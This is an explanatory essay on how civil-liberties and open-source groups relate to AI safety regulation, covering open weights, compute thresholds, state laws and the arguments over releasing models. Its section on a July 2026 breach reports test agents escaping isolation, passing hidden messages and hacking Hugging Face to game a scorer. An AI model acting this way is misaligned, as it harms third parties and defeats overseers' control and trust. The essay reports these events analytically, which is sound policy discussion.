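# Civil-liberties and open-source groups as allies or opponents of AI safety

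## The groups, the terms and the dispute in outline

The online civil-liberties and open-source software movements, both older than modern AI, now regularly take part in the politics of AI regulation. AI safety advocates are a newer group of people and organisations who campaign for rules to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI. From about 2023, they asked legislatures to place duties on the companies that train the largest models. Civil-liberties groups and open-source developers often opposed the resulting bills, arguing that they would burden speech, extend surveillance or stop people from sharing models freely. Both have also campaigned alongside safety advocates, especially against state surveillance.

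### The three constituencies

California law now defines the catastrophic risks that safety advocates want to prevent. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, regulates developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of the following: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

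Encode, a small American advocacy group led by its founder, Sneha Revanur, formally sponsored that law. Encode says it also played a part in two later state laws on frontier developers, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and in defeating a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. Foundations and individual donors fund the group. It refuses money from corporations, foreign governments and executives at the leading AI companies, though its *Donate* page reports gifts from rank-and-file employees at all of those AI companies.

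The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014, is much richer. Its mission, as quoted on Purdue University's *Future of Life Institute* page, is to steer powerful technologies "away from extreme, large-scale risks". According to the Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page, Elon Musk gave seed money for its early research grants, and in 2021 the programmer Vitalik Buterin made a gift, part of which is now an endowment. FLI accepts no money from governments or AI companies, including Musk's. It spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million in grants to other charities.

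Digital-rights groups defend speech, privacy and access in digital technology. The best known is the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which has represented technology users in court and in policy debates for 35 years. In *Statement of Matthew Guariglia*, his June testimony for EFF to a congressional subcommittee, Guariglia (2026) said the group is funded mainly by more than 30,000 dues-paying members, with under 5% coming from corporate sponsors. He described opposition to generative AI in mass government surveillance as the baseline for everything else EFF recommends, and he asked Congress to stop agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a warrant to collect. He acknowledged that AI tools have dramatically reduced the skill needed to find security holes in software. Several of his remedies were for the government itself, which he said should disclose the holes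 it finds, patch its systems promptly and invest in safer programming languages.

Comparing that testimony with SB 53 shows how two groups can both worry about AI without addressing each other's concerns. The statute's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so it does not cover the surveillance that EFF puts first when that surveillance is lawful.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) are American groups that date from 1994. EPIC's *Being a Non-profit* page gives the group's purpose as drawing public attention to emerging privacy and civil-liberties issues, and rules out corporate and government sponsorship. EPIC does use cy pres awards, which are money from class-action cases that a court directs to a charity whose work is close to the plaintiffs' interest. CDT works on civil rights and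 civil liberties in technology policy. Its foundation support includes two grants totalling $1.95 million, listed on the Packard Foundation's *Center for Democracy and Technology* page. The main body in Brussels is European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of national groups. EDRi's *Funding* page for 2025 lists funding from the Ford, MacArthur and Open Society foundations, among others, as well as membership fees and some individual and corporate donations.

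Open-source developers are a looser group, because anyone who publishes code or models for others to build on belongs to it. They defend the freedom to use, study, modify and share software without asking permission, and in AI policy they campaign to keep such releases lawful and cheap. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) maintains the movement's formal definitions. EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab, trains and publishes its own models, and its director Stella Biderman told Capacity Media's *Show Your Training Data* that transparency is at the core of its mission. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, supports open AI as an extension of its work for an open web. Commercial funding is common in the movement. OSI has corporate sponsors, and Mozilla's income comes mainly from search engines that pay for their place in Firefox. Some of the most important releases come from large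 companies, above all Meta, whose commercial reasons for publishing models may differ from a volunteer's.

Funding explains less of the dispute than one might hope. The safety groups refuse money from AI companies, EPIC refuses corporate sponsorship, and EFF accepts little of it. These are the organisations' own accounts, although FLI takes its spending figures from audited statements. The groups differ more clearly in how concentrated their funding is. FLI has one donor that is by far its largest, and it helps to fund Encode, whereas more than 80% of EFF's membership income comes from donations under $10,000.

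### Weights, fine-tuning and why nobody can recall a download

A language model turns text into numbers and puts them through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, and they make up most of the model's parameters. During training, a computer repeatedly compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual word and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. The trained weights hold nearly everything the model has learned. Running the model also requires its architecture (the plan of which numbers go where) and a program that does the arithmetic, but both are small compared with the weights.

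Meta's largest Llama 3 model, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), has 405 billion parameters. In a common format that uses two bytes per parameter, the model takes up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Running the model takes far more expensive equipment than storing it.

Fine-tuning is further training that starts from finished weights and uses a smaller, chosen set of examples to change the model's behaviour. Before release, Meta trained the model on general text, then fine-tuned it over several rounds on examples of instructions and good answers, and on human judgements of which answer was better. It added safety measures at the same stage. This matters for the policy argument because any caution a model learns through fine-tuning is stored in the weights, and anyone who has the weights can train the model further to behave differently.

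An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. A hosted model's weights stay on the developer's servers, and customers use it over the internet. If a developer learns after launch that a hosted model is dangerously good at something, it can retrain the model, filter requests, close accounts or switch the service off. None of these steps affects copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Meta could delete Llama from its website and sue people who break the licence, but a downloaded copy runs without contacting Meta, and its owner can pass it on.

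Safety advocates see releasing a model's weights as a mistake that nobody can undo. Openness advocates value that permanence because it means no company or government can take the model away. SB 53 lets developers decide whether to release weights. It counts making a model available for copying and modification as deployment, which requires the developer to publish a report. Its security provision requires large developers to explain how they protect *unreleased* weights.

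### Open weights and open-source AI

Companies often call a model open source when they have published only its weights. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) distinguished the two in October 2024, in version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition. The definition starts from four freedoms: to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. To make those freedoms usable, a developer must supply, under suitable terms, the parameters, the complete code for processing and filtering the data and for training and running the system, and "data information", which means enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

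Few prominent models pass. Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025) list EleutherAI's Pythia and GPT-J, along with OLMo, BLOOM, StarCoder and a few others, as examples of open-source AI; Llama, Mixtral, Granite and many other commercial systems fail. Meta's Llama 3 paper illustrates what is missing. It describes the data filtering in detail and gives the final mix (roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text), but it identifies the material only as "a variety of data sources", much of it from the web. An engineer could learn a lot about method from the paper but could not rebuild the model from it.

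Capacity Media expected the data requirement to upset companies that publish models but keep their training data private. Some free-software advocates objected that the requirement was too weak. They argued that training data is to a model roughly what source code is to a program, so a developer who withholds the data has not opened the model. An article on All Things Open sets out the reply, which is partly legal. European copyright exceptions let developers train on protected works but not redistribute them, so a duty to publish datasets could force developers to break the law. Such a duty would also rule out any open-source model trained on private material such as medical records.

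That reply is persuasive about what developers can lawfully publish, but it does less for an outsider who wants to check a model for bias or copied text and cannot get its training data. The Open Source Initiative's own wording has not helped settle the dispute. In one explanation, *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* lists "all legally shareable data" among the required components, while the definition itself requires a full description of the data and a list of what is obtainable and where, which a developer could provide without releasing any data.

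### Counting compute

Legislators who want to regulate only the most powerful models need a test that a company can apply before the model exists. Most have chosen training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute threshold is the number of FLOP above which legal duties apply.

For many language models the estimate takes one line. In its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) gives the approximation

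C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, the word fragments into which developers cut text. The six has a simple origin. As the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change costs about twice as much, which adds four.

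Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 15.6 trillion tokens, so

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

and this agrees with the figure Meta published. It is nearly four times the European Union's line of 10²⁵ and a little over a third of California's line of 10²⁶. The Commission tolerates an error of 30% in such estimates, and even an error that size would leave the model between the two lines. To reach California's threshold at the same size, Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens.

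The EU and California use their compute thresholds differently. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the text of the EU AI Act as amended to 27 July 2026, shows that a model above 10²⁵ FLOP is *presumed* to have the high-impact capabilities that bring extra duties. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold. Open release does not remove the extra duties. California's threshold is part of its definition of a frontier model, and the heavier obligations apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

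Compute is an imperfect stand-in for capability, and the formula shows part of the mismatch. It holds for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which activate only part of the network for each token, so researchers count only the active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, does this in its comparison of open models. A model with Llama's size and training data but only a tenth of its parameters active would come to 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below both thresholds.

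Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, creates another gap because the Commission's guidelines do not require the larger model's compute to count towards the smaller one's total. California's legislators knew that their threshold was provisional, and acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and may need further legislation.

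### The dispute in dates

Most of the legislative dates below come from *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier-AI rules up to June 2026 by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2023 | President Biden signs an executive order on AI safety; Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit |
| June 2024 | The EU enacts the AI Act |
| July 2024 | Meta releases the weights of its 405-billion-parameter Llama model |
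| September 2024 | Governor Newsom vetoes SB 1047, California's earlier and stricter frontier-AI bill |
| October 2024 | OSI publishes its Open Source AI Definition |
| July 2025 | Congress drops the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws |
| August 2025 | The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply |
| September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act; President Trump orders a federal task force to challenge state AI laws |
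| April 2026 | Anthropic restricts the release of Mythos, a model with a reported ability to find thousands of software vulnerabilities |
| June 2026 | The White House sets up voluntary government access to models before release |
| Mid-2026 | Illinois adopts SB 315, which makes outside audits compulsory |
| Late 2026 | Bargaining continues in Washington over a federal law, including the proposed FRONTIER Act |

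## The case for binding rules on frontier developers

Safety advocates disagree about how close the danger is and how heavy the rules should be. Their case for regulating frontier developers still has a common core, which runs roughly like this:

1. The most capable models can cause harm on a very large scale, or soon will be able to, either because someone misuses them or because they act in ways their developers did not intend.
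2. Most of that harm would fall on people outside the company, so a developer that looks only at its own costs will spend too little on prevention.
3. Competition wears down voluntary precautions, because a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals.
4. Nobody can undo a catastrophe by paying damages afterwards, so the law should impose duties that apply before a developer releases a dangerous model.

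### Capability, cost and competition

In 2024 the claim about capability was mostly a forecast. In its *Response to NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024), sent to a US government agency, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) accepted that the systems of the day were probably too limited to cause a catastrophe, but it was concerned about later ones. MIRI argued that developers had no reliable way to tell before training what a model would be able to do, or to rule out unexpected abilities afterwards.

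The forecast about hacking has since come true. The computer scientist Dawn Song has pointed to two tests, CyberGym and ExploitGym, in which frontier models found and exploited flaws in real software. The argument about biology is more speculative. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that a capable model might help someone turn a pandemic virus into a weapon quickly with widely available materials, while a defence would take years to deliver. He offered this as a worry that testing should settle.

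The claim about cost is ordinary economics, and it applies equally to a factory that pollutes a town downstream. A developer keeps the profit from being first with a model, while a hospital whose network goes down pays for the repair and its patients suffer. Lawsuits can move some of the cost back to the developer. But no company could pay for a pandemic, so the threat of a lawsuit deters developers less than the harm warrants.

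The best evidence on competition comes from people inside the companies. Song made her comment in support of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies. The signers describe each company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI research. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI as saying that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally."

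That is good evidence of the pressure people feel, but weaker evidence of what companies will do. OpenAI delayed its frontier training runs in the summer of 2026 without any law requiring it. However, it did so after an accident, and it chose the length of the delay itself. A more defensible premise is that companies sometimes stop, but the public cannot count on them to stop in time.

Bullock (2026) argues in *Congress Should Do Something* that existing law has not closed this gap. Bullock, a legal researcher who describes himself as "an AI safety guy", observes that Elon Musk's xAI complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a bare framework that describes its precautions in general terms. Illinois requires outside audits, but the developer chooses and pays its auditor, and Bullock expects auditors to compete to give developers the least trouble. He wants a federal agency that can set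 minimum standards for safety documents and license auditors.

Amodei asks for mandatory safety testing of every sufficiently capable model before release. Companies that say they favour regulation differ on how much they want. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that Anthropic endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests every six months and let the state attorney general sue. OpenAI endorsed a later version that had neither provision.

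### Why open weights raise a separate problem

A duty to test before release applies to any model, but many advocates have further concerns about open-weight models. They point out that downloaded copies cannot be recalled, that safeguards are easy to train away, and that the developer cannot see what people do with the model on their own machines. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* argues more generally that even well-meant openness can undermine safety if nobody can monitor misuse and respond to it.

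The argument rests mostly on uncertainty about what a model can do. A developer that misjudges an open release cannot undo it, and people may later find better ways to draw dangerous abilities out of the same weights. If MIRI is right that no test can rule out unexpected abilities, every open release of a sufficiently advanced model carries a risk that the developer cannot rule out beforehand.

Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, thinks safety advocates overrate a developer's power to switch off a hosted model. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026), he argues that revocation is a term in a service contract, so it affects only the company's customers, and the people safety advocates fear "were never customers". He adds that many of the strongest open-weight models come from companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, over which the US government has little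 power.

His point about reach is strong, and Amodei concedes much of it. Amodei says that barring American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models would do nothing about misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, and that testing would work only if China took part. The claim about customers is weaker. An attacker can open an account like anyone else, and when the most capable model is available only through its developer's servers, an account is the only way to use it. The off switch is therefore most useful while a model is well ahead of the best open ones.

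Few people on the safety side ask for a general ban on open-weight models. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* asked in August 2026 who was leading the campaign against open weights and answered "Nobody's admitted to it", though it noted that parts of the Trump administration leaned that way out of hostility to China. Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and says Anthropic has never advocated a ban. He would test open and closed models the same way and exempt less capable ones.

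Transformer's article *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* proposes stricter conditions for release as capability rises, and suggests that in future some weights might go only to verified users for approved purposes. MIRI's reasoning is the hardest to reconcile with any threshold, because a developer cannot show that a model falls below it without ruling out hidden abilities.

The companies' positions are harder to interpret. OpenAI had been warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models that July. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that days later OpenAI joined Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and dozens of others in a letter urging Washington not to restrict them. Anthropic was the most prominent company that did not sign. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, agreed with much of the letter but rejected its claims that openness necessarily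 makes safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

### The July breach of Hugging Face

The incident that now dominates this argument happened at OpenAI, which keeps its best models closed. In July 2026 the company was testing how well several of its models could hack, with their usual safeguards reduced. It used ExploitGym, a test in which an agent (a model that works through a task by running programs and other tools) has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had set up the agents to work separately and without internet access.

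They got around both restrictions. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in training runs began in May to leave one another messages in an internal software-package service, and they found a way to reach the internet through it. The service failed under the load on 4 July. The security team rebuilt it, which incidentally wiped the messages, and testing resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new message board and were online again.

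Two days later one of the agents found login credentials that users of Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, had left exposed on the web. The agents used the credentials and previously unknown security flaws to break into Hugging Face's systems. They ran code on dozens of its servers, gained full control of one and took a limited amount of private data.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. After an internal alert on 19 July, OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents, and it admitted its role on 21 July.

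OpenAI investigated the attack on Hugging Face with the security firm CrowdStrike, and Hugging Face published its own analysis. OpenAI also invited two staff members of METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) described what they learned from six days on OpenAI's premises in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged some 70,000 messages (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), and about 700 of these agents had joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the 1,200 ran an internal research model and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *AI Pacing Agreements* by the law firm Holland & Knight.

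The investigators also corrected the common account of the motive. The agents already had a shortcut that produced the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could make those answers look legitimate. This was unnecessary, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had found its answer. In its written reasoning, one agent described the intrusion as "arguably unauthorized" and then weighed this against the goal of solving the task.

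This is strong evidence for the capability premise in hacking but no evidence for it in biology. It is also relevant to who bears the harm. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products, while Hugging Face had to clean up its servers and, according to TechSpot, is not suing.

Companies have a poor record of policing themselves. An OpenAI team had seen agents using a message board in late May, but the people who handled the July outage did not grasp what that meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported several such missed signals. The public also depended on OpenAI's willingness to explain itself, and Fortune (2026) described other AI executives pressing the company for details in the week after it came forward.

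TechSpot reported that some security researchers blame human error and suspect that OpenAI had not isolated the test properly. They seem partly right, since the agents escaped through a shared service that had internet access. But the agents also had to exploit a flaw that nobody had known about, so a careful engineer could have made the same mistake. The case for regulation hardly depends on which account is right, because the law regulates careless operators in other dangerous industries too.

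The breach is more awkward for advocates on the question of when rules should apply. OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage, so a duty to test models before release would not have covered it. To prevent incidents like this one, the law has to cover what developers do with models inside the company.

Both sides found support in the fact that the models were closed. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, concluded that safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret", a remark that OpenAI (2026) printed in its announcement. He also complained that when his team first asked a leading American company's model to help analyse the attack, its guardrails hindered the work. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that the team instead used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to examine more than 17,000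 log entries.

OpenAI drew a different lesson, calling the incident a "warning shot" and predicting that other models, including open-source ones, would soon have comparable abilities. The safety argument is that OpenAI could at least take the model out of use once it understood what had happened, which no one could do with a model whose weights had been published. The models also had reduced safeguards during the attack, and anyone can reduce the safeguards on an open-weight model. Still, keeping the weights secret did not stop the July 2026 attack, which challenges the view that closed development is safe in itself.

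### The state sponsors' appeal

On 3 September 2026 five legislators behind the frontier-AI laws of California, New York and Illinois responded to the reports in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They too called the agents' behaviour a "warning shot". They asked the frontier companies to immediately set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", a jointly negotiated agreement to pace development until work on safety has overtaken the race for capability, with third parties able to verify compliance. The California State Senate's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* also linked the appeal to GPT-6 Astra, the first OpenAI model to reach the company's own "critical" level for hacking ability.

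The people who wrote binding laws also asked for a voluntary pact. They said that it would not replace government action, and that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could respond. Under a joint pact, unlike a promise by one company, no company has to slow down alone and outsiders can check who is cheating. The pact may still need government involvement. Holland & Knight warns that courts could treat an agreement among competitors to slow down as an illegal restriction of output under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, and that existing exemptions give only partial protection.

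### What advocates gain and risk by seeking allies

Advocates of binding rules have a practical reason to want civil-liberties groups on their side. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law. An endorsement from EFF or EPIC would also make the advocates more credible. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, says that scrutiny of open models could become regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to shut out competitors. That charge is much harder to make against groups that take little or no corporate money than against Anthropic and OpenAI when they ask for rules.

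Advocates can also argue that if officials are going to restrict models anyway, a statute with defined limits is safer than an emergency order. Civil libertarians might accept this argument on their own principles. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock objects that the government improvised the ban from powers meant for other purposes and gave the company no due process.

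Advocates risk losing the substance of their proposals. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that state bills moved towards transparency and away from liability after the fight over SB 1047, and xAI's thin framework shows how little an unwilling company can offer under a transparency rule. Advocates may also speak less plainly about the danger. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi praised the pacing statement for winning signatures by not spelling out the full threat to human survival, though he would have been more explicit.

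Support won this way can be shallow. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported that one Google signatory thinks deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he prefers planning to panicking.

Openness groups would probably ask for an exemption for open-weight models. Amodei could grant one for models below a tested danger threshold without weakening his position much. Anyone who shares MIRI's doubts about testing would see the same exemption as lifting regulation from models that nobody can take back once they are released.

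## The case for releasing model weights openly

Openness advocates do not usually claim that open models are harmless. Mozilla's 2023 *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which more than 1,800 people signed, concedes that malicious people can abuse openly available models and that ill-equipped developers can deploy them. It argues that proprietary technology has the same problems, and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. It calls the idea that tight proprietary control is the only protection against large-scale harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst".

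The signatories included people from EFF, CDT, Access Now, EleutherAI, Hugging Face and the Open Source Initiative, along with Meta, the French developer Mistral and the venture capital firm a16z. The coalition was too broad to agree on much detail, and the signatories acknowledged that they had differing views on how developers should manage and release open models. The text is good evidence that they shared a belief in scrutiny, but it doesn't commit anyone to opposing every condition on release. Mozilla (2024) came closer to a policy when it joined CDT in a letter urging the White House and Congress to use great caution before regulating the publication of open models. Mozilla also promised to answer claims about "unknown unknown" security risks, and such risks are roughly why MIRI distrusts any safety threshold.

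### Scrutiny and safety research

Researchers who study a hosted model see only its input and output text, on terms the developer sets. With the weights, they can record the values inside the network as it runs, change some of them and see how the answer changes. They can fine-tune the model to test how easily its safeguards can be removed. They can also repeat an experiment years later on the same model, whereas a company may alter or retire a hosted one. The Mozilla Foundation argued during the debate on the EU AI Act that permissive licences let researchers evaluate a model's safety.

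Researchers do use open-weight models. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), a study of the models that appear in research papers, found that open-weight models made up 59.3% of uses in papers that worked with more than one model family. In 2026, 87.2% of such papers included an open-weight family. These papers often compare many models, though, so they may include an open one only for comparison. The study also covers research in general rather than safety work.

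A company can also invite outsiders in, as OpenAI did after the July breach, but then the research depends on the company's consent. Open weights avoid that problem for published models, but they don't let researchers examine the newest closed ones. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, and The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* reported an estimate by CAISI, the US government's centre for AI testing, that Chinese models trailed the leading American ones by about eight months in May 2026. An independent researcher can learn a lot from a model that is eight months behind, but no outsider could have inspected the weights of the internal OpenAI model that did most of the damage in July.

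Releasing a model's weights does not guarantee that outsiders will examine them. Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 2 million public models on its site. About half had fewer than 200 downloads, while the 200 most popular accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. Outside scrutiny is probably about as uneven as downloads.

### How far the software analogy goes

Much of the confidence in scrutiny comes from open-source software. In its guide *Mozilla Foundation on Trustworthy AI*, the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI, describes open source as the best known way to make software secure and expects flaws in AI to be found and fixed just as quickly. Mozilla's *Introducing the Columbia Convening on Openness and AI* cites earlier attempts to limit open innovation, such as export controls on encryption in early web browsers, as a warning.

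Of the benefits of open-source software, reuse carries over best to open model weights. Hugging Face counts more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen, the model family published by the Chinese company Alibaba. A small company that wants a model for its own language or line of work can adapt an existing one instead of paying to train one from scratch.

People can inspect openly released weights as well as open source code, but the method is different. A programmer who reads source code can sometimes find the faulty line and explain what is wrong with it. Weights are billions of numbers with no readable instructions among them, so people inspect a model mostly by experiment. Experiments can reveal flaws in a model but cannot rule out others.

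Two committees of the US House of Representatives ran into this difficulty in November 2026, when they reported on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Although anyone can download and test those models, Uren (2026) found the committees' account of the specific risks "a bit handwavy" in a Lawfare column, because it relied on the possibility that ordinary security tests would miss something. The committees' concern resembles MIRI's worry about hidden abilities, although these lawmakers want more open models.

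Training data would help, but developers increasingly keep it private. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed the download history of 851,000 models on Hugging Face. According to The Decoder's summary of their findings, *China wins the open model race*, developers disclosed the training data for nearly 80% of popular models in 2022 but only 39% in 2025. One exception is Ai2 (2026), a non-profit lab that publishes its data, its weights and copies of its models saved at several points during training. Basdevant and François, in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, sensibly ask what each released component makes possible instead of sorting models into open and closed.

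The analogy between open model weights and open-source software is weakest when a flaw needs fixing. When maintainers fix a bug in open-source software, they publish a small change that others can read. Most users have a reason to install it because it protects them, though many copies still go unpatched. To fix a model, a developer usually has to train it further and publish new weights, and everyone who built on the old version then has to redo their work or live with the flaw.

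Fast turnover makes up for some of this. Hugging Face reports that people engage actively with an open model for about six weeks on average, so many users will soon move to a newer version. But someone who wants a model to help with an attack has no reason to update it. A software patch mostly protects whoever installs it, while many AI safeguards restrict the user. The comparison with encryption has the same weakness, since encryption mainly protects the person using it. So the record of open-source software supports openness as a way to find flaws and improve products, but it offers much less evidence about deliberate misuse.

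Some openness advocates are working on that gap. In November 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University held a meeting in San Francisco on openness and safety. Mozilla's *A different take on AI safety* (2024) sets out the resulting research agenda.

### Privacy and local control

People who run a model on their own machine need not send their questions to anyone. Digital-rights groups ought to find this the most attractive argument for open weights, because a company cannot leak, sell or hand over data it never received. It appeals to businesses too. Hindustan Times' *China's Lead in Open-Source AI Jolts Washington and Silicon Valley* gives the example of Oversea-Chinese Banking in Singapore, which has built around 30 internal tools on open models, including Google's Gemma for summarising documents and Qwen for help with code. Governments have a similar interest in running models on domestic hardware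 under their own laws, and South Korea has named five national champions to build competitive models at home.

Ordinary users can share in the benefit because most downloaded models are small. Hugging Face reports that their median size in 2025 was 406 million parameters, although the mean rose to 20.8 billion. A model with 406 million parameters takes up about 0.8 gigabytes, a thousandth of the size of Meta's largest Llama 3 model, and can run on a cheap laptop. Models that small are very unlikely to come near a compute threshold, so frontier regulation seldom threatens this kind of privacy. Regulation and privacy do conflict for a bank or ministry that wants to run a near-frontier model on its own servers.

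Open weights protect privacy only if people run them locally. At a House hearing he chaired in April 2025, Representative Jay Obernolte said that DeepSeek gave the Chinese Communist Party a backdoor to Americans' personal data (Hendrix and Lennett, *Transcript*, 2025). That fear makes sense for someone using DeepSeek's own app. A company that runs the downloaded weights on an isolated server can keep its data away from DeepSeek, although it still has to worry about flaws in the model.

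### Power, and who profits from openness

The signatories of the 2023 statement also feared that rushed regulation would concentrate power, and they wanted lower barriers for new companies. Open models limit the large laboratories' power because customers can switch to them. The startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek, and its chief executive told CNBC that the switch saves millions. Airbnb told the House committees that proprietary models offered "limited flexibility". Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, used an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot as the base for its own model.

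The ability to train the underlying models has spread much less than the ability to adapt them. Independent developers' share of downloads on Hugging Face rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025, but many of them compress, adapt and redistribute models that someone else trained. Training a competitive model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Open-source developers who depend on large companies for these models have good reason to ask why the companies give them away.

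EleutherAI and Ai2 publish models because open research is their purpose, while Meta and Nvidia have shareholders who expect a return. A company earns nothing directly from a free model, but it may attract users to whom it can sell other services, as Google does with its free Android system. Nvidia, which Hugging Face ranks as the strongest contributor among the big technology companies, has a simpler interest in selling chips. Developers optimise most open models for Nvidia's chips, so a popular open model tends to increase its sales, whoever made the model.

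Outside testers can find flaws in Llama whatever Meta hoped to gain by releasing it, so commercial motives don't make the arguments for openness false. Those motives matter more for predicting what companies will do next. Baidu and MiniMax, two Chinese developers that had favoured closed models, moved towards open release in 2025 and could move back when it suits them. The weights already published would remain available but would quickly become outdated. Legislators should therefore be wary of relying on corporate generosity to keep the market competitive. They also have reason to discount both a company's assurances about its own open release and a closed laboratory's warnings about its open rivals.

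### Regulating uses instead of tools

The computer scientist Andrew Ng objects to regulating models at all. In *Blenders Versus Bombs, or Why California’s Proposed AI Law is Bad* (2024), he distinguishes a technology, which has many uses, from an application, which is built for a particular need. An electric motor is a technology that can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Ng argues that if the law made motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use, they would close down or make motors too weak to be useful. He says nobody can judge whether a blender is safe by examining its motor. He thinks the same is true of AI models, so regulators should look at the products people build with them.

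Ng was writing against SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom later vetoed. As he read it, a developer might have been liable if someone used its model to cause harm such as $500 million in damage. He grants that no known defence stops people from fine-tuning an open model to remove its safety training. He also points out, citing research by Anthropic's own staff, that closed models are vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

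Ng's objection is most convincing against making developers liable for other people's misuse of a model. A volunteer who publishes weights cannot control how people use them, so a duty to prevent all serious misuse would amount to a ban on publishing. The objection is weaker against a duty to test a model or publish a safety framework, which a developer can meet without controlling anyone else.

Comparing a model to a motor also understates the risk. A motor is only one part of a bomb, and the builder still needs explosives and a guidance system, whereas a capable AI agent can do most of the skilled work itself. Some laws already restrict materials rather than their applications. The EU, for example, restricts the sale of certain common chemicals because people can make explosives from them, although most buyers have innocent purposes. A criminal who downloads a model may also never offer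 anything a regulator would recognise as a product. Laws against hacking would still apply, but they punish people after the damage is done, and only if the police can find them.

Ng could say that the danger in the July breach came from the application, meaning how OpenAI had set up its agents and their network. Safety advocates could answer that a much weaker model in the same setup would probably have harmed nobody. Both are right, which suggests regulating some model capabilities as well as some uses. The number of models covered would depend on marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what people can already do.

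### Competition from Chinese models

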